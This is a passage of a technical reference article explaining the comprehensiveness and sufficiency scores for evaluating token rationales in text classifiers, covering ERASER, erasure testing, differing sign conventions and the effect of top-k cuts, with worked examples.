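# Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for token rationales in text classifiers

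## Rationales, token attributions and testing by erasure

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two scores for checking an explanation of a text classifier's decision. The explanation is a set of words that a person or a method has proposed as the reason for the decision. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing those words from the text lowers the classifier's confidence, and sufficiency measures how much keeping only those words lowers it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2020) gave the two scores their standard form as part of a benchmark, a shared collection of datasets and measures for comparing methods.

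A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed list of classes. It outputs a probability for each class, and these add up to one. For a film review with the classes "positive" and "negative", the output might be 0.2 and 0.8, in which case the classifier predicts "negative" with a confidence of 0.8. Before classification, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding.

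A rationale is a set of input tokens offered as the reason for a classifier's prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) includes an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If a classifier labels this review negative, most readers would accept the single word "disappointed" as the rationale. But if "Iran" appeared mostly in negative reviews in the training data, a classifier could predict the same label from "Iran" alone, and readers would still find "disappointed" just as convincing.

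### Two sources of rationales

Select-then-predict models choose a rationale before they make a prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes one with two neural networks. A generator selects words from the text, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The networks are trained together, without labels showing which words to select, to reduce a loss with three parts: the squared error of the prediction, a penalty for each selected word, and a penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. In a test on predicting appearance ratings from beer reviews, the generator selected about 14 per cent of the text, and 96 per cent of the selected words were in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance.

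The other source is an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. After it makes a prediction, a separate procedure computes a token attribution, which gives each token a numerical score for how much it mattered to the prediction. The procedure may use derivatives of the output with respect to the token embeddings (a gradient attribution), or the attention weights that many networks use to combine information from different tokens. Another well-known procedure, LIME, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. An attribution only ranks tokens, so a further rule is needed to choose which ones form the rationale. The most common rule, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), is to take the k tokens with the highest scores, which gives a top-k rationale.

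DeYoung and colleagues computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency only for attributions. They regarded select-then-predict models as "inherently faithful" because the way these models are built shows which text the predicting part used. For these models, they reported only how well the rationales agreed with human ones. Attributions lack this guarantee, since the classifier may use every token regardless of the scores assigned afterwards. Sufficiency would also measure little in a select-then-predict model, because keeping only the rationale gives the predicting part the same input it had before.

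The exemption assumes that the selecting and predicting parts are independent, as DeYoung and colleagues state in a footnote. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) show in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* what can happen when they are not. For example, an opaque classifier could read the full review, and a selector could then pass on the first word if that classifier's answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier can recover the answer by counting words. It sees only the rationale, but the rationale explains nothing because the opaque classifier has already made the decision.

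Such a code can appear without anyone designing it. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict a select-then-predict model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, its predictions were right 69 per cent of the time for the model of Lei and colleagues, against 50 per cent by chance. For FRESH, a system whose two parts train separately, the figure was 54 per cent. The experiment shows that the signal is present, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that the predicting part need not use it. Their film review illustrates another problem. A selector could choose "negative" because of "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", having learned in training that this word leads the predicting part to the same label. The highlighted word would then be the whole input to the final step, but not the reason for the decision. So "inherently faithful" describes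 the step from rationale to prediction, but not necessarily the step from text to rationale.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what people would mark as the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set much of the vocabulary, argues that confusing the two is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that forecast. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of how the model reached its forecast, which may be worse than having no account.

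Asking people to highlight the reasons in a text and counting the overlap with a rationale measures the rationale's plausibility but cannot establish its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give three reasons in the same piece. People have no access to the model's workings, and if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Their highlights show what ought to decide the label, which depends on the task and not on the model. An explanation also has to cover wrong predictions as well as right ones. When a classifier labels a glowing review negative, the human highlights for "positive" do not help explain what went wrong, and a rationale that matched them would be misleading.

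Checking whether people work better with explanations also fails to show whether the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their accuracy would rise.

Human highlights are an unstable record of human reasons. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to mark the words and phrases in film reviews that recommended for or against seeing the film. One annotator marked about five passages per review and another marked more than eleven. In four cases, a passage that one annotator marked as support for "positive" overlapped with a passage that another marked as support for "negative".

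*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied sufficiency and comprehensiveness to human highlights on six datasets, with several kinds of classifier. The highlights often scored poorly. On five of the six datasets, the highlighted words alone preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than those of much simpler classifiers. RoBERTa, a large pretrained network, was the most accurate model in the comparison. Since the highlights were the same for every model, a fixed set of human highlights cannot correctly identify what each of these models relied on.

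The ERASER results also show that agreement with human highlights and comprehensiveness can rank attribution methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, gradients and LIME on seven datasets. Attention's token rankings agreed best with human highlights on five datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, attention had an agreement score of 0.42, against 0.28 for LIME, but removing its top-ranked tokens lowered the classifier's confidence by an average of 0.13, against 0.19 for LIME's. Concluding from this that attention is less faithful than the other two methods assumes that comprehensiveness measures faithfulness.

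Researchers can check an attribution against a known right answer only if someone has planted that answer. In a protocol by Bastings and colleagues, described in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers insert an artificial cue word into the training texts, confirm that the trained classifier uses it, and check whether an attribution ranks it near the top. For ordinary text and ordinary classifiers, researchers have to infer from the classifier's behaviour which words it relies on.

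### Erasure

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both rely on erasure, the inference that removing a token should change the classifier's output if the token mattered to the prediction and leave it roughly the same otherwise. In the example review, if deleting "disappointed" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.8 to 0.3, that would count in favour of "disappointed" as the rationale. If the probability stayed at 0.8 and dropped only after "Iran" was deleted, that would count against it. The test requires only the classifier and the text, not human judgement or a correct label.

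Testing by erasure relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They report it as a premise of common practice, without endorsing it. The assumption can easily fail in language. Carton and colleagues describe a Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, of which the annotator highlighted only one. Deleting the highlighted attack lowered the classifier's confidence by just 0.001, because the other attack was enough for the same verdict. But the highlighted attack also fully supported the prediction on its own, so the small drop doesn't show that it had no influence. This is one reason for using two scores, one for removing the rationale and one for keeping only the rationale.

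Erasure was first used in text classification to train models. Zaidan and colleagues, who also introduced the word "rationale" in this sense, made contrast examples from each film review by deleting a passage that the annotator had highlighted. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to be less confident about the contrast examples than about the original review. With the largest training set, this raised accuracy on new reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. They also tried both parts of the later erasure test on the training texts. Classifiers trained on reviews without the highlighted passages did worse than those trained on full reviews, and classifiers trained on the highlighted passages alone did worse still, so a good deal of usable evidence lay outside what the annotator had marked. They also noted that deletion leaves ungrammatical sentences, which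 may cause problems for a more elaborate model.

Grading explanations by erasure owes much to work on images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) sought an objective way to compare heat maps, which colour each region of an image by its importance to the classifier. They replaced small squares of the image with random noise, starting with the square the heat map ranked highest, and tracked the score of the predicted class. A better heat map made this score, plotted as a perturbation curve, fall more steeply. They insisted that a heat map shows what matters to the classifier's output and need not match human intuition. On one of their three image collections, heat maps made from derivatives did worse than a random order of squares, which might not have been apparent from looking at the pictures. For text, Li, Monroe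 and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased input words and parts of a network's internal representation to see how the decision changed. They also used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the decision.

The names of the two scores come from work on select-then-predict models. Lei and colleagues required a rationale to be short and sufficient for nearly the same prediction. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a selector can meet both requirements by using a code, for instance by selecting the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. This failure, which they called degeneration, leaves the real evidence in the unselected words. They therefore added a third requirement, comprehensiveness,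 meaning that the unselected words should not suffice to predict the label. To enforce it, they trained another network to predict the label from the unselected words and trained the selector to make that network fail. Zheng and colleagues later objected that a selector can also satisfy this third requirement by selecting all the evidence and hiding the code among it.

Yu and colleagues used comprehensiveness and sufficiency as training conditions on how much information about the label a set of words contains. DeYoung and colleagues kept the names in ERASER but used them for measurements of a trained classifier, based on its confidence in its own prediction. A word may be informative about the label and still have no effect on a particular classifier, so a rationale can do well in one sense and badly in the other.

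### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) puts seven existing English datasets into one format, each with class labels and rationales marked by people. Average length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, to 4,761 in Evidence Inference, which consists of full articles on clinical trials. The other five cover commonsense questions (CoS-E, 28 tokens), reading comprehension (MultiRC, 303), fact-checking (FEVER, 327), film reviews (774) and yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ, 3,583). The share of text that annotators marked also varies widely, from about 1 per cent in Evidence Inference to 27 per cent in e-SNLI. Annotators had often marked enough evidence to justify the label without marking all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales for part of the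 data. They built ERASER so that researchers could compare explanation methods on the same datasets, both for agreement with human rationales and for faithfulness. They offered their faithfulness scores as a starting point and wrote that "how best to measure rationale faithfulness is an open question".

The scores are still in use. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside measures of agreement with human highlights. The question also remains open, since Shanklin and colleagues proved in 2026 that the two scores can rank the same two explanations of a single prediction in opposite order.

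## The two scores for a single rationale

DeYoung and colleagues define both scores for one text and one rationale at a time:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x\r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale, and x\r is the text without the rationale's tokens. The classifier is m, and the subscript j marks the probability it gives to class j. Class j is the one m predicts for the full text, and it stays the same in every term, even when m predicts a different class for the shortened text.

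Suppose again that deleting "disappointed" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.8 to 0.3. With two classes, the classifier now predicts "positive" with a probability of 0.7. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the original prediction, "negative", so it is 0.5. Comparing the probabilities of the two predicted classes, 0.8 and 0.7, would give only 0.1 and hide the change in prediction.

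Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, use the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as an example. The classifier predicts "positive" with a confidence of 0.7, and the rationale is "like acting is great". Without those words, the input is "I this movie. The" and the confidence in "positive" falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. With the rationale alone, the confidence is 0.8, so sufficiency in ERASER's form is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, and this rationale does reasonably well on both.

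### Ranges and negative values

Let c be the classifier's confidence in class j on the full text. Each score subtracts a probability from c, so both lie between c − 1 and c. The best comprehensiveness is c, which occurs when the classifier gives class j zero probability after the rationale is removed. The best sufficiency is c − 1, which occurs when the classifier gives class j a probability of 1 from the rationale alone. In the example, c is 0.7, so comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.7 and sufficiency cannot fall below −0.3.

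Hsia and colleagues point out that a higher c leaves more room for good comprehensiveness but less for good sufficiency. As the probability of the predicted class, c must be at least 1 divided by the number of classes. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels c and leaves the confidence on the rationale minus the confidence on the rest of the text, which can't exceed 1.

The range matters when comparing classifiers. If a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of only 0.55, no rationale can have a comprehensiveness above 0.55, however faithful it is. On short film-review snippets, Carton and colleagues found that their logistic regression model often gave probabilities between 0.5 and 0.7.

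Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident after losing the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency is less strange. It means the classifier is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, which can happen when a text contains evidence on both sides and the rationale leaves out the evidence against the prediction. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a film-review snippet for which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone received a higher probability of "positive" than the whole snippet did. ERASER's results also include negative sufficiency, such as an average of −0.154 for LIME on the yes/no questions of BoolQ.

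Because lower sufficiency scores are better, the metric favours rationales that leave out counterevidence. Suppose a classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.7 for a text containing praise and complaints, but 0.95 for the praise alone. The praise then has a sufficiency of 0.7 − 0.95 = −0.25. Adding the complaints to the rationale moves sufficiency back towards 0, which is a worse score, even though the complaints affected the classifier's confidence. The complaints belong in a rationale meant to explain how the classifier reached 0.7, but not in one meant to give only the reasons for "positive".

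### The complement of a rationale

The complement of a rationale consists of all the tokens outside it. Removing a rationale and keeping only its complement produce the same shortened text, so a rationale's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency of its complement:

comprehensiveness(r) = m(x)_j − m(x\r)_j = sufficiency(x\r)

Treating the leftover words as the rationale exchanges the two scores. In the example from Hsia and colleagues, the original rationale has a comprehensiveness of 0.3 and a sufficiency of −0.1, so the leftover words "I this movie. The" have a comprehensiveness of −0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.3.

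Both scores therefore measure the loss of confidence when only part of the text remains. High comprehensiveness means that the rest of the text is not enough for the prediction, but it does not directly show that the rationale is enough. The identity holds only if the experimenter removes tokens the same way for both scores, so it fails if they delete tokens for one and replace them with a blank symbol for the other.

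### Redundant words and broken phrases

Two invented reviews show how the scores behave when one word's effect depends on another. In the first, the classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.9 if the review contains "great", "superb" or both, and 0.5 if it contains neither. In the second, the confidence is 0.9 with "not bad", 0.1 with only "bad", 0.4 with only "not", and 0.5 with neither word. The other words in both reviews have no effect.

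| Rationale | Confidence on the rationale alone | Confidence on the rest | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| great, superb | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| not, bad | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The word "great" has a sufficiency of 0 because it supports the prediction on its own. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, because "superb" still supports the prediction when "great" is removed. A filler word such as "the" would have the same comprehensiveness. Only a rationale with both adjectives reaches 0.4. If the review had five such adjectives, a rationale with four of them would still have a comprehensiveness of 0. A rationale therefore needs every redundant cue to score well on comprehensiveness, but only one adequate cue to score well on sufficiency.

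Removing only "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which suggests the opposite label, and confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Removing the whole phrase leaves a neutral review, with confidence at 0.5. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.8 for "not" but only 0.4 for the whole phrase. A more complete rationale can score lower because comprehensiveness also increases when removing part of a phrase leaves words that contradict the prediction. Sufficiency correctly ranks the whole phrase best here, at 0, compared with 0.5 for "not" and 0.8 for "bad".

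Combining the two scores helps in this example, but not reliably. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores, and report the sum. The sum is 0.4 for "not bad" and 0.3 for "not". If the classifier's confidence on "not" alone were 0.55 instead of 0.4, the sum for "not" would rise to 0.45, higher than the sum for "not bad".

The scores can also disagree without any negation. Shanklin and colleagues proved this by constructing a model with four input features, which can stand for four words. Adding a word never lowers the model's confidence. On a scale where the full text gives 1 and an empty text gives 0, words 2 and 3 together have a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while words 3 and 4 have 0.70 and 0.95. Words 2 and 3 are therefore the better rationale by sufficiency, but words 3 and 4 are better by comprehensiveness.

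The same example shows the limits of judging words one at a time. Removing word 1 alone lowers the confidence by 0.60, and removing word 2 alone lowers it by 0.15, while removing either of the other words alone lowers it by less. Yet words 1 and 2 together do worse than both other pairs on both scores, with a sufficiency of 0.95 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70. These two words alone give a confidence of only 0.05, but adding word 3 raises it to 0.95.

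Shanklin and colleagues do not treat such reversals as measurement error. A rationale can be a claim that the prediction depends on certain words, which comprehensiveness tests, or a claim that those words are enough for it, which sufficiency tests. In the "great" and "superb" review, "great" is enough for the prediction, but the prediction doesn't depend on it. Someone who offers "great" as the rationale has to say which claim they are making before either score can count against it.

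### Length

Neither score penalises length by itself, so adding words that have no effect on the classifier leaves both scores unchanged. If the rationale is the whole text, keeping it changes nothing, so sufficiency is 0. Its comprehensiveness is the full-text confidence minus the confidence on an empty text. In both invented reviews this is 0.4, the same as for the two relevant words alone.

Yu and colleagues had a separate compactness condition, which limited the number of selected words and the number of breaks between selected passages. They noted that without it the whole text would trivially satisfy the sufficiency condition. ERASER's two equations contain no such limit, so a comparison between rationales of different lengths can favour the longer one just because it is longer. The usual remedy is to compare rationales of the same length, which still requires choosing that length.

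Kamp and colleagues observed this kind of effect in human rationales. In HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, several annotators highlighted the same texts. For all four classifiers in the study, keeping every word that any annotator highlighted gave better average sufficiency than keeping only the words that all of them highlighted. The combined highlights may contain better evidence, but they also keep more of the text.

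Carton and colleagues proposed a way to detect irrelevant words in a rationale. They removed a growing share of its tokens at random and plotted how quickly each score worsened. If many of the words are irrelevant, both scores should change slowly. If the rationale contains redundant cues, sufficiency should change little, but comprehensiveness should fall quickly because each cue removed from the rationale can still support the prediction from the rest of the text. If the words depend on each other, sufficiency should worsen quickly and comprehensiveness slowly. The two invented reviews fit these last two patterns. Removing "superb" from its pair leaves sufficiency at 0 but cuts comprehensiveness to 0, while removing "bad" from "not bad" worsens sufficiency at once and even raises comprehensiveness.

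By this test, human highlights in film reviews, film-review snippets and Wikipedia comments contained a lot of redundancy. Highlights for reading comprehension (MultiRC) and for inference between sentences (e-SNLI) contained more words that depended on each other. The fact-checking data (FEVER) is harder to classify because both of its curves fell quickly, which indicates a concise rationale in the paper's scheme, but the paper's discussion attributes the pattern to irrelevant words.

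### Human rationales under the two scores

Carton and colleagues tested human highlights with four types of classifier: logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network for text) and RoBERTa. Comprehensiveness was very low for logistic regression and random forests, and about 0.3 to 0.5 for RoBERTa. A classifier that starts out nearly certain and drops by that much keeps half or more of its confidence after all the highlighted words are removed.

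Annotators' instructions did not reliably predict the result. Film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, even though nobody had asked the annotators to mark all the evidence. Accuracy also did not always fall when confidence did. When the text was reduced to the highlights, RoBERTa's confidence fell by an average of 0.23 on e-SNLI and its accuracy fell too, but on MultiRC its accuracy rose even though its confidence fell by an average of 0.15.

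Four examples from the study show different ways for a human rationale to score badly. In ERASER's form, the numbers are as follows.

- **A missing word.** A fact-checking example asks whether the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's highlight left out the album's title. Sufficiency was 0.995, close to the worst possible value, and comprehensiveness was 0.224.
- **A redundant cue.** For the Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the highlighted attack had a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001, the same pattern as "great" and "superb".
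- **Words that were needed but not enough.** In an e-SNLI example, one sentence describes a man who "sits" on a couch and the other has him "laying" down on it. The annotator highlighted those two words. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, but sufficiency was 0.998.
- **A decision based on absence.** A friendly Wikipedia comment contains no attack, so the annotator highlighted nothing. Sufficiency was 0.029 and comprehensiveness was 0.

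Carton and colleagues blame the annotators for the first two results and the scores for the last two. Faithfulness concerns the rule the classifier actually learned, so their verdict on the couch example is open to question. They argue that "sits" and "laying" are truly sufficient, and that the rationale looks bad only because the classifier had not learned the expected rule. But this classifier evidently needed more than two words. Two isolated words may also have been such an unnatural input that the result is weak evidence of how the classifier handles full sentences.

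A more basic problem arises with the friendly comment, whose rationale is empty. Removing an empty rationale changes nothing, so its comprehensiveness is 0 by definition. Its sufficiency is nearly perfect because the classifier also predicts "no attack" for an empty text. The classifier predicts "no attack" for the comment because it contains no insults, and no set of words in the comment can express that. The problem affects a whole class of predictions, since highlights covered less than 5 per cent of the average comment without an attack, compared with 35 per cent of comments with one. Carton and colleagues responded by rescaling both scores with the null difference, the gap between the classifier's confidence on the full text and on an empty one.

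The scores also depend on when training stops. Carton and colleagues evaluated RoBERTa after each pass through the training data and found that the rescaled scores kept changing after accuracy had stabilized. They warn that such changes could decide a close comparison between explanation methods.

Kamp and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test in 2025 with four other models: BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo. On average, BERT's confidence fell when it was given only the human rationale, while ModernBERT's tended to rise. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, texts with good sufficiency were not easier to classify correctly. BERT and GPT-Neo classified clearly more texts correctly in the tenth with the worst sufficiency than in the tenth with the best. The researchers concluded that the score measures the influence of the surrounding text more than the strength of the rationale,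 and suggested calling it "contextual impact".

Part of that result may come from the arithmetic of the score. Their illustration uses the probability of the correct label, not the predicted one. When a classifier gets a text wrong, it gives the correct label a low probability, and that probability cannot fall by more than its own value. Large drops will therefore tend to come from texts the classifier got right, whatever the quality of the rationale.

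### Signs and scales in use

Researchers have published both scores in several forms, often under the same names. Suppose a two-class classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on the full text, 0.2 without the rationale and 0.9 on the rationale alone. The results could then appear as any of the following:

| Form | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | 0.6 | −0.1 | high, low |
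| Sufficiency with its sign reversed | 0.6 | 0.1 | high, high |
| Clipped at zero, sufficiency subtracted from 1 | 0.6 | 1 | high, high |
| Divided by the full-text confidence | 0.75 | −0.125 | high, low |
| Logarithm of the confidence ratio | −1.39 | not usually reported | low |
| Change of predicted label | 1 | 1 | high, high |

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher values are better, which they find more natural. Carton and colleagues clip negative differences to 0 and then subtract the sufficiency difference from 1, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same form before rescaling. Clipping had little effect on the results of Carton and colleagues, but it would remove the negative average that Kamp and colleagues found for ModernBERT.

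*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) cites ERASER for the scores but divides both differences by the full-text confidence and reports them on a scale up to 100. A fall in confidence from 0.5 to 0.25 therefore counts as 50 and a fall from 1 to 0.75 as 25, although ERASER's equations give 0.25 for both. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each final score by that of a random baseline, so a value above 1 means better than random.

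The logarithmic form usually appears beside the ERASER scores as "log-odds", as in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025). Despite the name, it is the logarithm of a probability ratio, the confidence after replacing the top-ranked words divided by the confidence before. More negative values are better. It separates cases that a plain difference treats as nearly equal. Falls from 0.98 to 0.02 and to 0.0002 differ by only about 0.02 in probability, but their logarithmic scores are −3.9 and −8.5.

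*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports this effect in a related setting, where experimenters alter a language model's written reasoning and measure the change in its answer. When the answer flipped, the change in probability was almost always close to 1, while the change in log-probability still varied between interventions. Even so, the two measures ranked cases almost identically. The choice between them matters more for averages, which a few extreme changes in log-probability can dominate.

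Scores based only on whether the predicted label changes ignore the model's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets comprehensiveness to 1 if the label changes when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency to 1 if the label stays the same when only the rationale is kept. With two classes, comprehensiveness is therefore 0 if removing the rationale lowers confidence from 0.99 to 0.51, but 1 if it lowers confidence from 0.51 to 0.49.

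Some papers, such as *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), describe the scores as changes in the probability of the true class rather than the predicted class. The choice matters only when the classifier is wrong. If there are two classes, both scores then change sign, because any probability the predicted class loses goes to the true class. A rationale that fully accounts for a mistake would therefore have a negative comprehensiveness score.

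Papers even differ on whether higher or lower scores are better. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) treats higher sufficiency as better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which adapts the scores to generated text, treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as better, the opposite of ERASER. Readers cannot compare published numbers without checking the formula, the class and the direction. For example, a sufficiency of 0.95 is close to perfect in the form used by Carton and colleagues, but in ERASER's form it means that the rationale alone preserved almost none of the classifier's confidence.

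## Averaging over top-k fractions and the effect of k

Researchers score a token attribution by taking its k highest-ranked tokens as the rationale and testing them, either at one value of k or at several values with the results averaged. DeYoung and colleagues define both versions in ERASER. The choice of k values can change which of two attributions scores better, even for the same text and classifier.

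### One cut at the human length

With a single cut, k is a constant k_d for each dataset d, equal to the average length of the rationales that people marked in that dataset. The score then measures how much the classifier's confidence changes when it loses, or keeps only, as many tokens as a person would typically highlight. Each score needs only one run of the classifier beyond the run on the full text.

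In ERASER's training data, the average human rationale has about 4 tokens in e-SNLI, 7 in CoS-E, 50 in MultiRC and 110 in BoolQ. These lengths depend partly on what the annotators were asked to do. In the validation data for film reviews, the ordinary annotations cover about 7 per cent of the text, while the exhaustive ones cover 19 per cent. For Evidence Inference, the shares are 1.4 and 4.5 per cent. New instructions to annotators could therefore change an attribution's faithfulness score without any change to the attribution or the classifier. A classifier also doesn't have to rely on as many tokens as a person needs to justify the label.

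Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, object that researchers have no obvious way to set k without human rationales, and that scores from different datasets are not comparable because k_d differs between them. For example, removing k_d tokens takes out about a quarter of the average text in e-SNLI but about 1 per cent in Evidence Inference.

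### ERASER's average over five cuts

The alternative is to average over several cuts. DeYoung and colleagues use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, which they call bins. Their Equation 3 for comprehensiveness is:

AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ (k = 0 to |B|) [m(x)_j − m(x\r_k)_j]

Here |B| is the number of bins, five, and r_k contains all the tokens up to and including bin k. For sufficiency, r_k replaces x\r_k. The name AOPC, "area over the perturbation curve", comes from the image tests of Samek and colleagues. The average drop in confidence corresponds to the area between the perturbation curve and its starting level.

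The sum runs from 0 to 5, so it has six terms for five bins. The ERASER paper does not explain the extra term, but if the formula is read literally, r_0 is an empty rationale. This term adds 0 to comprehensiveness, because removing nothing leaves the confidence unchanged. It adds the null difference to sufficiency, because keeping nothing leaves an empty text.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses the same five percentages but divides by |B| and has no empty bin. A comprehensiveness score of 0.30 in this form becomes 0.25 in Equation 3, five-sixths as large. For sufficiency, the gap between the two forms depends on the null difference, which varies by classifier. If the average over the five cuts is 0.10, Equation 3 gives 0.15 when the null difference is 0.4, but 0.10 when it is 0.1.

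For a given text and classifier, the empty bin adds the same amount to every ranking's score, so it doesn't affect which attribution scores better. It can still distort comparisons between two classifiers, because their confidence on an empty text may differ for reasons unrelated to any attribution.

### An example with 20 tokens

Suppose a text has 20 tokens, of which only three affect the classifier. The tokens c1 and c2 are redundant cues, like "great" and "superb" in the earlier review, and d is a separate, weaker cue. The classifier's confidence is:

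0.2 + 0.5 (if c1 or c2 is present) + 0.2 (if d is present)

The confidence is therefore 0.9 on the full text and 0.2 on an empty text. Attribution A ranks the tokens d, c1, c2, followed by the 17 tokens that have no effect. Attribution B ranks them c1, c2, d, followed by the same 17.

| Tokens in the rationale | Comprehensiveness, A | Comprehensiveness, B | Sufficiency, A | Sufficiency, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
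| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 or more | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With one token, A has better comprehensiveness and B has better sufficiency. With two tokens, both results reverse. From three tokens on, the two attributions select all the relevant tokens and tie. If annotators had marked an average of three tokens, a single cut at k_d would show no difference between A and B.

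The reversals happen where a cut separates c1 from c2. B's one-token rationale (c1) and A's two-token rationale (d and c1) both contain c1 but not c2. Like a rationale with "great" but not "superb", they score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

If the effects of tokens added up, the two scores could not disagree in this way. Comprehensiveness would be the total effect of the tokens inside the rationale, and sufficiency would be the total effect of the tokens outside it. The two would always sum to the null difference, so changing the rationale to improve one score would improve the other by the same amount.

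### Rounding and repeated sets

An average over percentages also needs a rounding rule. In a 20-token text, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent are 1, 2, 4 and 10 tokens, but 1 per cent is a fifth of a token. If the software rounds this up to one token, A's average comprehensiveness over the five cuts is

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.40

and B's is

(0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.38.

If the software rounds 1 per cent down to no tokens, the first term for A becomes 0 and its average falls to 0.36. B's first term was already 0, so B stays at 0.38 and now scores better than A.

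Rounding up also makes the 1 and 5 per cent cuts select the same token, which then counts twice in the average. ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations of language models, skips any cut that selects the same tokens as the previous one and takes the plain mean of the scores at the remaining cuts. In the example, this leaves cuts at 1, 2, 4 and 10 tokens. The averages are 0.45 for A and 0.475 for B, so B again ranks above A.

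Skipping repeated sets prevents double counting, but it makes the number of terms in the average vary from text to text. The score for a 20-token text is averaged over four cuts and the score for a 200-token text over five, so the 50 per cent cut has a weight of a quarter in the short text and a fifth in the long one.

If no rationale is left at any cut, ferret returns 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency. The formula for an empty rationale also gives 0 for comprehensiveness, but for sufficiency it gives the null difference, which is 0.7 in the example. A few such texts could noticeably worsen a dataset's average sufficiency.

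Rounding matters most for short texts. One per cent of a text is less than one token if the text has fewer than 100 tokens, and the average e-SNLI text in ERASER has 16. For a 16-token text, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent are 0.16, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 8 tokens. Rounding up gives 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, while rounding down gives 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8.

### Other sets of cuts

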